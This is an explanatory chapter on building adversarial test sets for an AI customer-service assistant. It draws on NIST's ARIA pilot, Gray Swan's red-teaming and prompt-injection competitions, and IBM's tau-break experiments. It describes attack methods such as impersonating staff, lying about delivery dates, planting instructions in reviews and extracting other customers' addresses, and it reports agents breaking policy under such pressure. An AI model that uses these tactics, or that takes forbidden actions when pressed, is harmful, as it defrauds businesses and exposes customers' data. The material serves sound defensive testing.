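- In model testing, the messages came from a script. According to the appendices of NIST (2025), it had three questions about television, eight about meals and five about travel. Most were ordinary, though one asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better".
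- In red teaming, people tried to break the guardrails. For example, they tried to get the ending of a series out of the application, or to make the travel planner recommend a place that didn't exist.
- In field testing, people used the applications for their intended purpose. They looked up a series, planned a meal and planned a trip, and before each of these tasks they chatted with an application about a topic of their own choice.

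NIST told field testers to continue until they felt they had the information they needed, and told red teamers to make the guardrails fail. Schwartz and colleagues planned to use red teaming to find out how many violations testers could produce and under what conditions, and field testing to find out how often people encountered helpful or harmful information in regular use and what they intended to do next. They suggest that the red teamers' messages could serve as a proxy for adversarial behaviour and the field testers' messages as a proxy for innocent behaviour.

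The sources give different numbers of testers because they count different things. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit organisation, recruited the red teamers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in an online exercise in September and October 2024, which was open to any adult living in the United States. They attacked three models. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) calculates scores for three combinations of application and scenario, using data on testers' opinions from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Those scores drew on 196 annotated sessions, while the whole pilot had 508 annotated dialogues.

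NIST used questionnaires and annotation to measure the results. After each task, field testers rated how helpful, accurate and complete the information was, and said whether they trusted the application and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort it took and whether they had changed strategy. Seven annotators labelled the dialogues, noting for example whether a guardrail had failed or the information was out of date. According to *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024), annotators treat all three levels the same way so that differences between them can be seen.

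NIST converted the answers and labels to scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. It published these for three of the combinations:

| Score | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All measures, model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| All measures, red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| All measures, field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
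| Guardrail violations, model testing | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| Guardrail violations, red teaming | 3.87 | 5.40 | 4.24 |
| Guardrail violations, field testing | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |

Red teaming produced the worst combined score for the travel planner, field testing for the television assistant, and scripted testing for the meal planner, so these results don't show that attackers always expose the most problems. However, the combined scores cover more than safety. They measure how valid and reliable the answers were, and they include complaints about stilted dialogue and padding.

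The guardrail scores are more direct evidence on whether ordinary use covers adversarial use. Annotators gave higher scores for violations in red teaming than in field testing for all three applications, as one would expect if attackers find failures that regular users don't. For the meal planner, the script scored even higher than red teaming.

NIST's figures do not support a firm comparison, though. According to its report, applications can't be meaningfully compared, because each column combines a different product with a different task. Comparing testing levels within a column is also risky, because the scores have no uncertainty estimates, some rest on small samples, and each level combined a different set of questions. Greenberg and colleagues also used medians for some field-testing results and means elsewhere, which can shift a score by itself. The report gives raw counts of violations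 (49 labels with a violation and 218 without, in the "calibrated" set), but these pool all three levels, so they can't show whether attackers caused more violations than regular users did.

Field testers gave the television assistant poor marks for being unhelpful and incomplete, with a risk score of 5.00 on each, but their score for seeing spoilers was 0.0. Annotators who read the same dialogues scored guardrail violations at 3.26. The assistant may have been withholding harmless information, which counts as a violation but seems to the user like an incomplete answer. If so, the field testers noticed a real fault that a red team looking for spoilers might have paid little attention to.

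Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap between the script's high score for the meal planner and the field testers' milder opinion. The users may have missed problems that the annotators saw. The model may handle single scripted messages poorly. Or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. The pilot doesn't show which explanation is right, and a furniture shop with a handful of scripted questions could face the same uncertainty.

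The pilot also cannot show how common attackers are. NIST assigned people to be attackers or regular users, so the proportions reflect recruitment rather than real traffic. NIST expects larger field tests to show how often an application has good or bad effects, and for whom. Executive Gov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that the work continues through a group of outside organisations that will help develop the programme's tools for assessing risk.

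### Are attackers too few to matter?

The furniture shop's owner could accept all of this and still object that one session in 2,000 isn't worth the money, because time spent on attacks is taken from the other 1,999 customers. Risk depends on both how often something happens and how much harm it does, so answering the objection takes a calculation. All the figures that follow are invented.

Suppose the assistant fails in 2% of ordinary sessions, and each failure costs the shop 4 euros in staff time. Failures then cost an average of 8 cents per ordinary session. There are 1,999 ordinary sessions for every adversarial one, so attacks cost the shop as much in total only if the average adversarial session costs about 160 euros. If each successful attack gets one refund at the 200-euro limit, attackers would have to succeed in 80% of their sessions to reach that average.

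If undeserved refunds were the only danger, the owner would be largely right. The 200-euro limit probably protects the shop better than testing against a long list of refund attacks would, as long as someone has tested that the limit holds, including when an attacker asks for several refunds in a row.

The answer depends on how much a successful attack costs the shop. If a leaked address costs 20,000 euros in legal work and lost customers, attacks cost as much as ordinary failures once 1 in 125 adversarial sessions ends in a leak. If a shop's assistant can agree to large discounts on large orders, a single successful attack could cost thousands, as the British business owner feared.

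The frequency of attacks isn't fixed either. There may be only 50 adversarial sessions a month because most attacks fail and people give up. If a trick starts to work and 400 people each use it to take 200 euros, the shop loses 80,000 euros in an afternoon, as much as ordinary failures cost it in ten months. This is an extreme case, since not all of them would succeed and somebody should notice. But an owner who stops testing because there are few attackers is relying on a number that could rise if the defences get worse.

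The shop can score the two kinds of failure separately. GitHub faced a similar choice, because dismissing a real password can do more harm than showing a developer an unnecessary alert. Its engineers set a limit on how much worse the system could get at catching real passwords, then looked for the version that removed the most false alarms within that limit. The shop could likewise rule out any version of the assistant that leaks addresses under attack, then choose the remaining version that helps customers best.

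The owner's objection is strongest for a product that only a few trusted employees can reach, or one that has no money to pay out and no secrets to reveal. The furniture assistant fits neither description, so its team needs attacks in the test set, though not in equal numbers for every attacker's goal. The calculation suggests putting more effort into attacks that seek other customers' data than into attacks that seek refunds, which a fixed limit already caps.

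## Collecting attacks from real traffic and from recruited people

The furniture shop can find attacks by real users in the live assistant's logs. It can also recruit people to attack a test copy, for wages, a prize or fun. Programs can write attacks too, using attacks by real people as a starting point.

### Where attacks appear in the shop's records

The easiest sessions to collect are those that a filter flagged or in which the assistant refused a request. Most of these will be failed attacks, but they are worth keeping because an attack that fails on this version of the assistant may work on the next.

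Successful attacks tend to turn up elsewhere, in refunds or complaints, and the team has to work back from those to the session. If somebody talks the assistant into a refund after the 30-day limit, the first sign may be an entry in the accounts. If the shop refuses to honour a discount, the customer may dispute the charge. If somebody obtains another customer's address, the shop may not find out until the victim complains.

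Abandoned sessions are harder to interpret, because a person who leaves after three messages may be a frustrated customer, an attacker who gave up, or an attacker who got what they wanted. People using the product for free homework help are even harder to spot, since nobody complains about it.

### Reading sessions that no filter flagged

A team that collects only flagged sessions will test the assistant only on attacks its filter already catches, and the results will look better than they should. The team also has to read unflagged sessions, but a random sample of them will contain almost no attacks. The table shows one way to divide the reading for a month of the shop's traffic. All the figures are invented, and a real team would not know the number of attacks in advance.

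| Group of sessions | Sessions | Attacks among them | Sessions the team reads | Attacks it can expect to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 400 | 20 | 400 | 20 |
| Not flagged, but with a warning sign | 2,000 | 20 | 500 | 5 |
| All the rest | 97,600 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

The team can expect to find about 25 attacks by reading 1,900 sessions with warning signs, compared with about one in 1,900 sessions picked at random from the whole month. The warning signs must not depend on the filter. They could include a refund outside the normal rules, a later complaint, more than 20 messages, or the same request in several wordings.

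The team can also use these numbers to estimate roughly what the filter misses. It reads a quarter of the sessions with a warning sign, so finding five attacks there suggests a total of about 20. The last group is much less informative. If the team finds no attacks in 1,000 sessions, it can be 95% confident only that attacks make up less than about 0.3% of the group, which could still mean nearly 300 attacks. From the random sample, the team could tell if the filter was missing a huge number of attacks, but not whether it had missed 10 or 200. The sample is still worth reading because it may contain a kind of attack for which nobody has thought of a warning sign.

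A reviewer then has to decide whether each suspicious session is an attack. A customer who asks three times for a late refund may just be upset about the desk. For each attack, the reviewer notes the goal and the technique and saves everything a complete test case needs.

### What public collections of real chats contain

Researchers have published large sets of real conversations with chatbots, and a team might hope to learn from them how common attacks are. The best known is WildChat, with about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. *WildChat* (2024) reports that one program for detecting toxic language flagged 8.12% of users' messages and another flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. A researcher who used only the second program would have missed more than half of the messages the first one flagged, though some of those may have been harmless. According to the second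 program, 88.51% of the toxic messages were sexual.

For *ToxicChat* (2023), four researchers labelled a random sample of messages to a public demonstration chatbot and judged 7.22% of them toxic. They also noticed users trying to trick the chatbot into toxic replies with text that looked partly harmless. They labelled these messages separately because they expected detection programs to struggle with them.

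These percentages are a poor guide for a furniture shop, where the user who poses as an employee to get a late refund may be polite. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) has the same limitation on a larger scale. It scored 2.2 million conversations for toxicity and counted one as a jailbreak attempt if the user's side scored above a threshold, a method that would class a polite impostor as an ordinary customer.

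The same researchers read a sample of conversations from two hacker events and from a website where people shared their wildest chats. Even there, most conversations were not jailbreak attempts. People asked general knowledge questions or tested what the system could do, which the researchers thought was probably preparation for a later attempt. If they are right, an attacker's innocent opening questions belong in the test case too.

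WildChat's users are also unusual. They got free access to a chatbot in return for their conversations, and *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that this may have encouraged sensitive or forbidden uses. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that heavy users are over-represented.

Some researchers remove attackers before they draw their sample. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used WildChat to study how AI systems fail their users. It dropped conversations that the AI refused at once or that were tagged adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, then drew 100,000 from the rest. That is reasonable for a study of ordinary use, but a shop that tested its AI product on this sample would be testing it against almost no attacks.

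### Removing personal data

WildChat's users agreed twice to the publication of their chats, and its creators replaced users' IP addresses with codes. *AI Fiction in the Wild* reports that some conversations still contained personal and sensitive information because users had typed it. The creators took steps to remove it after other researchers alerted them.

The shop's customers only wanted to ask about a desk, so the team should be stricter with their data. Deleting the account name isn't enough, because someone trying to get another customer's data may type that customer's real name and order number, and the victim may never have used the chat.

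The team should replace these details with invented ones rather than black them out, because the test won't work unless the assistant has an order number to look up. This means inventing a customer, putting a matching order in the test copy's database, and making the same substitution everywhere in the session, including the assistant's replies and the records of its tool calls. Software can find most email addresses and phone numbers, but a person should still read the result, since a phrase like "my sister above the bakery in Mill Street" identifies someone without naming her. The team should do all this before sharing the session with anyone who wasn't already allowed to read the logs.

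### Staff, specialists and security testers

Logs contain only what people have already tried. To collect other attacks, the shop can start by asking its own customer-service staff to write some. They have heard many excuses for late returns and know which ones work on their colleagues. They also know how a real employee would word a request to waive the rule, which an impostor has to imitate. But they are less likely to think of hiding instructions in a product review.

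A security tester would think of that and check whether the refund tool can run twice on one order, but may not know which excuses sound normal in a furniture shop. Some questions need a specialist, such as a paediatric nurse to judge whether the answer about bunk beds and seizures is dangerous, which a tester without medical training probably can't do.

Experts can apparently find many attacks in a short time. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes an October 2024 exercise in NIST's ARIA programme, in which about 40 AI researchers spent two days at a conference in Arlington, Virginia, attacking several AI systems, including Meta's Llama model and a product that generates video avatars. They reportedly found 139 new ways to get past safeguards. Some involved asking in languages such as Marathi or Telugu, which a team that works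 only in English would have missed. The furniture shop has Polish customers, so somebody should attack its assistant in Polish.

The organisers completed a report on the exercise but had not released it when The Decoder wrote about it in 2025. People familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that officials had held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST declined to comment. Kennedy and colleagues discuss what may be the same event, an in-person exercise that followed ARIA's online one. An unnamed American body facilitated it. Without the full report, outsiders can't check how different the 139 methods were or try them on newer products.

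### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

A crowd can try far more attacks than 40 experts can. Some organisers turn the work into a game, such as Gandalf, in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. Others offer prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one of the largest prize competitions. The security company Gray Swan ran it from March 8 to April 6, 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

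Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models that the organisers had set up as agents, which can use tools to act. The attacks took place in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one, the attacker tried to get an assistant to reveal another patient's medical records. Other goals included getting a model to make forbidden purchases or produce prohibited content. Participants could attack directly or through planted text, and did not know which model they were attacking. Software judged each submission almost immediately, and participants who disagreed could appeal to human experts at AISI.

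Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed in every scenario. The paper also gives average success rates of 12.7% overall, 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for planted text, so it must have counted or averaged differently for those figures. Planted text worked far more often than direct attacks, which is a concern for a shop whose assistant reads product reviews.

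Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* set out how it would divide $171,800 in prizes:

| Prize | Total | How to win it |
|---|---|---|
| Most successes | $86,000 | Rank high in one of the first three weekly rounds or overall; each pairing of model and scenario counts once per person, and speed breaks ties |
| Share of all successes | $45,000 | Receive part of three $15,000 pools, in proportion to the number of successes |
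| First to break a model | $25,800 | Be the first to succeed in all of a round's new scenarios on one model, for $300 |
| Excessive caution | $10,000 | Be one of the 20 people who find the most harmless requests that agents refuse, for $500 |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | Be one of the first 50 new participants to succeed, for $100 |

The rules banned automated tools, and participants had to keep their successful attacks private until 30 days after the competition.

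Gray Swan (2025) paid prizes to 161 people, and more than 90% of participants earned nothing. The top five had 924 successes each and were ranked only by speed. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, there were at most 968 pairings to break, so these five probably had none left. The top ten together had 8,955 successes, about a seventh of the total, so the collection heavily reflects a few people's habits.

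The prize money works out at less than $3 per successful attack, which is cheap. However, none of the attacks involved a real shop's return policy or an attempt to keep a real purchase.

### The sequel on planted text

Gray Swan followed this with a competition devoted to indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, for $40,000 in prizes. The attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email, a code comment or a review. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

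A few skilled people again had a large influence. One person wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The organisers had removed exact duplicates, but these attacks stayed in because they differed by a few words. A team that copied all 63 into its test set would count one technique 63 times. It should group similar attacks and keep a few from each group.

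The shop can't use these success rates to predict how often the dishonest sofa supplier would succeed. Attacks were easier for participants because they could see the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger, whereas the supplier would have to guess. The organisers had also made attacks easier by asking some vendors to switch off the filters that normally protect their models. On the other hand, a participant could plant only one message and could not follow it up after seeing the agent's reply.

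Dziemian and colleagues then tried a selection of the successful attacks on the other models. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, of which there were only 44, worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten the weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. This suggests that recruited testers should attack the best-defended version of an application, because attacks that beat a weak version may fail against a better-defended one.

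A shop can't download most of these attacks. The organisers gave each model developer the data on its own models, and two government institutes the full set. They published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. They will run the larger benchmark for others on request, but it tests models in the competition's scenarios, so the shop still needs people to attack its own refund tool.

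One of the institutes was the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents competitions as a way to find attacks on models that already resist the known ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bug bounty for attacks on agents in the software that customers use, which is closer to testing a whole application. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company reopened its competition platform in October with $300,000 in prizes.

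A bug bounty pays people who report faults, and even a small company can offer one. It should run on a test copy of the product with invented customers, because a bounty hunter trying to prove a leak could otherwise expose real addresses. Bounties also tend to miss people who can earn more by exploiting a fault than by reporting it, such as someone with a trick that yields 200 euros each time when the bounty is 100.

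### What the rules pay for

Testers look for whatever the rules reward. In the 2025 competition, a second successful technique against the same model and scenario didn't improve anyone's ranking. This scoring is fine for comparing models, but a test set needs the second technique too. Speed decided ties, which gave people a reason to reuse a working trick instead of looking for another. For the prize for examples of excessive caution, Gray Swan required each person's examples to be meaningfully different. A similar rule for attacks might have produced more variety.

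Other contests reward different habits. GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, a contest by the mobile operators' trade association, doesn't penalise failed attempts but breaks ties in favour of people with a higher success rate. *CrowdStrike 推出国际 AI 安全挑战赛*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a 2026 game by the security company CrowdStrike in which players earn points for solving puzzles and lose some for every token (a word or part of one) in their prompts. This scoring favours short attacks, so the journalist's long, patient attack on the newsroom vending machine would have scored badly.

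The furniture shop would do better to pay an hourly wage plus a bonus for each new pairing of goal and technique, with a larger bonus for anything that exposes customer data. The wage lets people spend an afternoon on a difficult attack even if it fails. The team should ask them to record failed attacks too, because it can't calculate a success rate from successes alone.

Instructions matter as much as pay. If the team says only "break the assistant", many testers will try to get an insult or a silly poem, because those are easy to get and fun to share. If the team gives a tester an account with a desk delivered 47 days ago and asks them to get a refund, it will learn how the assistant handles refund requests. But precise instructions only cover goals the team has thought of, so testers should also have some time to try whatever they like.

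Some recruits have motives besides money. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* profiles Cameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company who started attacking models for fun. He took on more than 1,000 of Gray Swan's challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000. People like him are skilled and persistent, but few will think like a customer trying to get a free wardrobe.

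Testers may also care how their work is used. The 2025 competition's rules stated that Gray Swan did not train its defences on participants' attacks, but Forbes later reported that the company uses data from the platform to train its filter and its automated attacker. The policy may have changed or may differ between contests. The shop should tell its testers at the start how it will use what they write.

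### How researchers build adversarial data sets

A team short of time could also borrow attacks from published data sets. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who make or use such data. They found three approaches:

- Some adapt an existing data set. This is quick and makes results comparable with earlier work, but the borrower also takes over somebody else's idea of harm. One interviewee found that a set with more than 100 harmful actions consisted mostly of the same few in different words.
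- Others write a new set from scratch, sometimes with a model's help. They have more control, but they still have to choose which harms to include. One left out stigmas that did not seem reasonable to his own team and to people living in the United States.
- Four interviewees drew on people's conversations with models, from organised challenges or from real use. They valued the creativity of these attacks, though one of them said that no such collection could ever be representative, because new attacks keep appearing.

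Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that practitioners often overlook the context in which people use a system, the type of interaction, and the particular users who could be harmed. Nineteen of the 22 practitioners worked with single messages rather than whole conversations. None reported red teaming with specialists from outside computer science.

All the interviewees had a background in computer science, 15 were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so they were not typical of product teams. Somebody who builds a public data set for every kind of chatbot can't know the furniture shop's return period, so some neglect of context is unavoidable, but a product team has less excuse. One interviewee did begin by asking about the application's purpose, for instance whether it served an insurance company.

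Even a team that knows its product well can easily forget to ask who could be harmed. A generic list of attacks might include "obtain a customer's address". At the furniture shop, the person asking could be a violent former partner who wants the delivery address for the customer's new sofa. Someone who knows the customer's full name and birthday can answer security questions that would stop a stranger. The team would probably think of this case only if it asked who might want a particular person's address and why.

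One researcher's laboratory, according to the interviews, lost access to OpenAI's models because its red teaming produced harmful content, which broke the terms of use. A shop that rents its model should get the model developer's permission for the tests before asking 20 people to attack it.

### The strain on testers

Collecting attacks can be distressing for the people who write and read them. A person who searched WildChat for toxic messages would mostly read sexual material. Recruited attackers may have to write abuse or ask for instructions to hurt people, and then judge whether the reply would work. Most of the furniture shop's attacks are about refunds and are no more upsetting than ordinary customer service work, so the strain falls mainly on those who test for prohibited content or read the flagged sessions.

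The shop should describe the material before anyone agrees to the work, and let people turn down a goal without losing pay. Software can sort the worst sessions into a separate queue so that nobody opens one unexpectedly, and people can take turns on that queue in short shifts. A session with an obvious label needs only one reader. Testers shouldn't get a bonus for each success with this kind of material, because it pays them to carry on when they would rather stop. Customer-service staff also need a real choice, since some of them will already have been insulted by customers that day.

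## Constructing attacks from the product's own rules

Traffic logs and recruited attackers miss some attacks. Perhaps no customer has tried to get two refunds on one order, and no tester has thought of it. The furniture shop's team can find many of these missing attacks by going through the product's rules, because each rule forbids something that somebody might want. Single messages are the simplest attacks to build this way. A whole conversation takes more work because a person or a program has to play the attacker and react to the assistant's replies.

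### From a rule to several hundred messages

Google's guide to adversarial testing begins with the product's policy on what it must not do. Each point in the policy should have a safeguard, so each point is also a possible failure to test. The team writes a small "seed" set by hand, with dozens of queries per category, and then expands it with software. At the furniture shop, the list might begin like this:

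| Rule | What the attacker wants | Kinds of seed message |
|---|---|---|
| No refund more than 30 days after delivery | Money back for a desk delivered 47 days ago | A false claim to be staff; a false delivery date; an appeal to pity |
| One refund per order | A second refund | A claim that the first payment never arrived |
| No personal data about other customers | A former partner's new address | A claim to be the other customer; a request to confirm an address the attacker half knows |
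| No discount above 10% | 40% off a sofa | A rival's price that doesn't exist; a promise supposedly made in an earlier chat |

The assistant's system prompt won't contain all the rules. Some are in the returns policy on the website, some are in the staff handbook, and some are unwritten because experienced staff take them for granted. For example, an employee on the phone wouldn't tell a stranger which day a customer will be at home for a delivery. The assistant can also look up the delivery day, but its instructions may not cover this. The team can find such rules by asking customer-service staff what they would never do.

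Google advises making the seeds as similar as possible to the inputs the product would receive in real use. Openly abusive messages make poor seeds because filters catch them easily and the team learns little about the rest of the application.

A language model can then rewrite each seed. Google asks for variety in topic and in wording, which includes length, vocabulary, and whether the request is direct or only hinted at. But twenty rewordings of the desk request all test the same part of the returns policy. Requests to return a mattress the customer has slept on, a wardrobe bought as a wedding present, or 30 chairs ordered for a café would test other parts.

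Suppose the shop has 12 rules and the team writes 30 seeds for each, 360 in total. If a model writes ten versions of every seed, the team has 3,600 messages. Many will be unusable. The model may leave out the false claim that made the message an attack, or make a polite impostor obviously malicious. It may also make up an order number that isn't in the test database, so that the assistant passes the test only because it can't find the order and therefore pays no refund.

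The team therefore has to delete duplicates, as Google recommends, and somebody should read at least a sample of the rest to check that the messages still seek the forbidden result. If 1,500 messages remain, the set will be four times the size of the seed set, but it may contain few new ideas.

Google also warns against examples that fit several labels. If one message asks for both a late refund and another customer's address, and the assistant refuses only the refund, a single pass or fail grade can't record both results. Real attackers may well combine requests, so the team could keep a few such messages in a separate group and grade each request on its own.

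### Models that write attacks

Using one language model to write test questions for another goes back at least to Perez, Huang and colleagues' *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). According to *AART* (2023), a paper from Google, they tried several methods, the simplest of which was to instruct a model to write the questions. They also trained models to write them, including by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for output that scores well. A shop would probably start with plain instructions, which need no labelled examples.

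*AART* adapts the instruction method to new applications. A general request for attacks might miss what is specific to a product, so the paper uses recipes with blanks for the policy, the use of the product, the topic and the region. The furniture shop could fill the blanks with 12 rules, four uses (product advice, delivery, returns and order lookup) and three languages, which gives 144 combinations. (These numbers are invented too.) Some combinations make no sense, but the team can use the list to find cases it has no test for, such as a Polish request for somebody else's address during an order lookup. *AART* recommends letting machines find the common problems so that people can concentrate on rarer ones.

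More recent methods start from the company's procedures. *PolicyGuide* (2026) mentions IntellAgent, a 2025 system that generates tests from a graph of policies. *SAGE* (Shi, Dai and colleagues, 2026) similarly turns a written procedure into a diagram of decision points, such as whether a bill is unpaid, and the actions that follow from each decision. Software then lists every route through the diagram and generates conversations for each. For rare routes, it works backwards to find what the customer would have to want and what the records would have to show.

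This would help the furniture shop find combinations of conditions that its tests miss. If returns depend on whether the order is recent, whether the item is damaged, and whether the shop has already paid a refund, there are up to eight cases, and an ordinary test set may cover only two or three.

However, *SAGE* uses "adversarial" mainly for difficult customers. Its most adversarial users are angry or face an emergency, such as a safety hazard, and demand an immediate solution. Some of them are entirely in the right. A shop that filled its test set with angry customers could end up with no attackers, since a fraudster has good reason to stay calm. The team could get attacks from the diagram by taking each route that ends in a refusal and writing a customer who lies to get a refund instead.

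*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) has a model do something similar. The model receives the company's policy, the state of the database and the correct sequence of actions for a task. It then designs a customer who tries to trick the agent wherever the agent could change a record, for example by demanding that a phone company reactivate a line whose contract has expired. An agent that checks every claim and follows the policy must still be able to reach the correct result, and a later review rejects impossible tasks.

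The furniture shop should have the same requirement. If a test customer's lies are consistent with every record the assistant can see, even a perfect employee would pay the refund. A failure on that test would be a reason to change the records or the refund process, but no rewording of the assistant's instructions could fix it.

### Why public attack collections fit a product poorly

Downloading existing attacks would be easier than writing new ones from the product's rules. Google suggests using existing data sets to establish a baseline, then working more closely on the failures that matter for the product.

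Neither a public collection of attacks nor a model's published safety scores can cover the shop's own rules, such as its return period. Model developers can also prepare their models for the attacks in a public collection, so a good result may show only that the model has encountered those attacks before.

Researchers at IBM built whole conversations for an experiment that gives some evidence that a general technique is a poor substitute even when the goal fits the product.

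### How IBM turned a customer-service test into a security test

The starting point was τ-bench (tau-bench), a public test from 2024 for AI customer-service agents. It covers an airline and an online shop. In each task, a language model called the user simulator plays a customer with a request. The agent gets the company's written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. After the conversation, software compares the agent's tool calls with the correct ones.

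Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, point out that τ-bench's customers don't plan how to get around the policy. Writing new tasks for customers who do would have meant designing policies, tools and requests that all fit together. The researchers adapted the existing tasks instead and called the result τ-break. For the airline, they worked in four steps:

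1. They ran an agent on every task with orders to satisfy the customer whatever the policy said.
2. They compared its actions with τ-bench's list of correct actions and kept the extra ones.
3. They inspected each extra action by hand to see whether it broke a rule in a way that mattered, for example by cancelling a non-refundable ticket or selling insurance after the booking.
4. They kept the tasks with such a violation, 20 out of 50, and relabelled them so that the forbidden action counted as a successful attack.

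The second step is a subtraction of one set of actions from another:

candidate violations = actions without the policy − correct actions

The furniture shop could do this with its own ordinary tests. In the case of the desk delivered 47 days ago, the correct action is to look up the order. A copy of the assistant without the return rule would look up the order and then pay the refund, so the refund is the only extra action. Someone has to check that each extra action breaks the rule, because the copy might also do something harmless, like looking up the same order twice. Once the team confirms that the refund breaks the rule, it has a test in which the attacker wants that refund and succeeds if the refund tool runs.

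Relabelling also changes what counts as a failure. If a confused agent neither cancels the ticket nor explains why it hasn't, it has served the customer badly, but the attacker has gained nothing. τ-bench would count that as a failure of the agent, but τ-break counts it as a failed attack.

The subtraction method can only find forbidden actions that the ordinary customers' requests lead to. If none of the shop's ordinary test customers asks about another person's order, running the rule-free assistant won't produce an attack on personal data. The team would have to write that attack from the rules.

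For the online shop in τ-bench, Nakash and colleagues instead added a rule that the agent must verify a customer's identity before taking sensitive actions, and gave it a tool to do so. If the agent carried out a previously legitimate request without this check, it now violated the policy. This produced another 30 tests. A furniture shop could do the same whenever it introduces a rule, by checking its ordinary tests for correct actions that the new rule would forbid.

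### What a user who knew the policy achieved

The researchers then built a simulated attacker from several cooperating programs. One finds the parts of the policy that block the request. Others plan a story to get around them and select which facts to leave out. The last one talks with the agent and reacts to its replies. The researchers compared this attacker with simpler ones and with a plain user who asks for the forbidden thing without any strategy.

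With GPT-4o as both attacker and agent, the airline results were as follows:

| Simulated user | Share of conversations in which the forbidden action happened |
|---|---|
| Generic jailbreak | 35.0% |
| Plain user | 42.5% |
| Repeated insistence | 47.5% |
| Direct prompt injection | 47.5% |
| Emotional pressure | 50.0% |
| Policy-aware attacker | 70.0% |

The generic jailbreak did no better than simply asking. It may even have done worse, but each row covers 20 tasks with four conversations each, so the difference between 35.0% and 42.5% is only six conversations. The policy-aware attacker's lead over the plain user is 22 conversations, which is harder to attribute to chance. A shop that tests its assistant with a downloaded list of jailbreaks could therefore get results that make the assistant look much safer than it is.

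The plain user's 42.5% is the failure rate for customers who ask for something forbidden, not for customers in general, because τ-break had already removed the tasks in which the customer wanted nothing improper. The agent broke its rules for about two in five people who just asked. Many such people in real life wouldn't be adversarial, since passengers often don't know what their fare allows. A furniture shop that found a similar rate should fix the problem before spending much time on clever attacks.

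The same agent was much harder to beat at the online shop. The plain user never succeeded, and the policy-aware attacker succeeded in 2.5% of conversations (three out of 120). One likely reason is that the new identity rule required only one check, which the agent could do with a tool, whereas the airline's rules depend on several conditions, some of which a passenger can lie about. But the 30 tests covered only the identity rule, so the 2.5% doesn't show how well GPT-4o would enforce a return period. Some other models did badly even on the identity check. Qwen2.5-70B skipped it in 18.3% of conversations with the plain user and 31.7% with the policy-aware attacker.

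The policy-aware attacker could read the agent's entire policy, which most real attackers cannot do. When the researchers removed the part that analyses the policy, the attacker's success rate at the airline fell from 70.0% to 55.0%. Removing the part that plans the story reduced it to 46.6%, close to the plain user's rate. Removing the part that withholds damaging facts only reduced it to 67.5%, which offers little support for the researchers' view that withholding them was important.

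Real attackers are more likely to know some of the policy's rules than others. The furniture shop publishes its 30-day limit, so every attacker can know it. It doesn't publish the rules for when staff may make an exception, but a former employee would know them. The team could give most simulated attackers only the information on the website and give a few the staff handbook.

The researchers also used the test set to compare defences. Telling the agent that the policy outranked the customer's requests did not help much. Repeating the policy before each reply helped more, especially when the reminder contained only the relevant rules. Even with that defence, the policy-aware attacker succeeded at least once in four tries on more than 80% of the tasks.

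These percentages describe old models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other agents in the experiment are from the same period. The method of building the tests is still much more relevant than the scores.

### Newer tests of the same kind

Results from 2026 show that the problem persists, although none repeats IBM's experiment on a current leading model. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) used τ³-bench, a successor to τ-bench with 50 airline and 114 retail tasks. Its simulated customers had no special attack strategy. The researchers labelled the recorded conversations and found at least one broken rule in 123 of 164 runs of GLM-4.7-Flash and in 151 of 163 runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both are small models, and the labels may include minor, harmless slips. A team still needs this kind of figure for comparison, because if an assistant breaks a rule just as often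 with ordinary customers as under attack, the attacks haven't revealed anything new about that rule.

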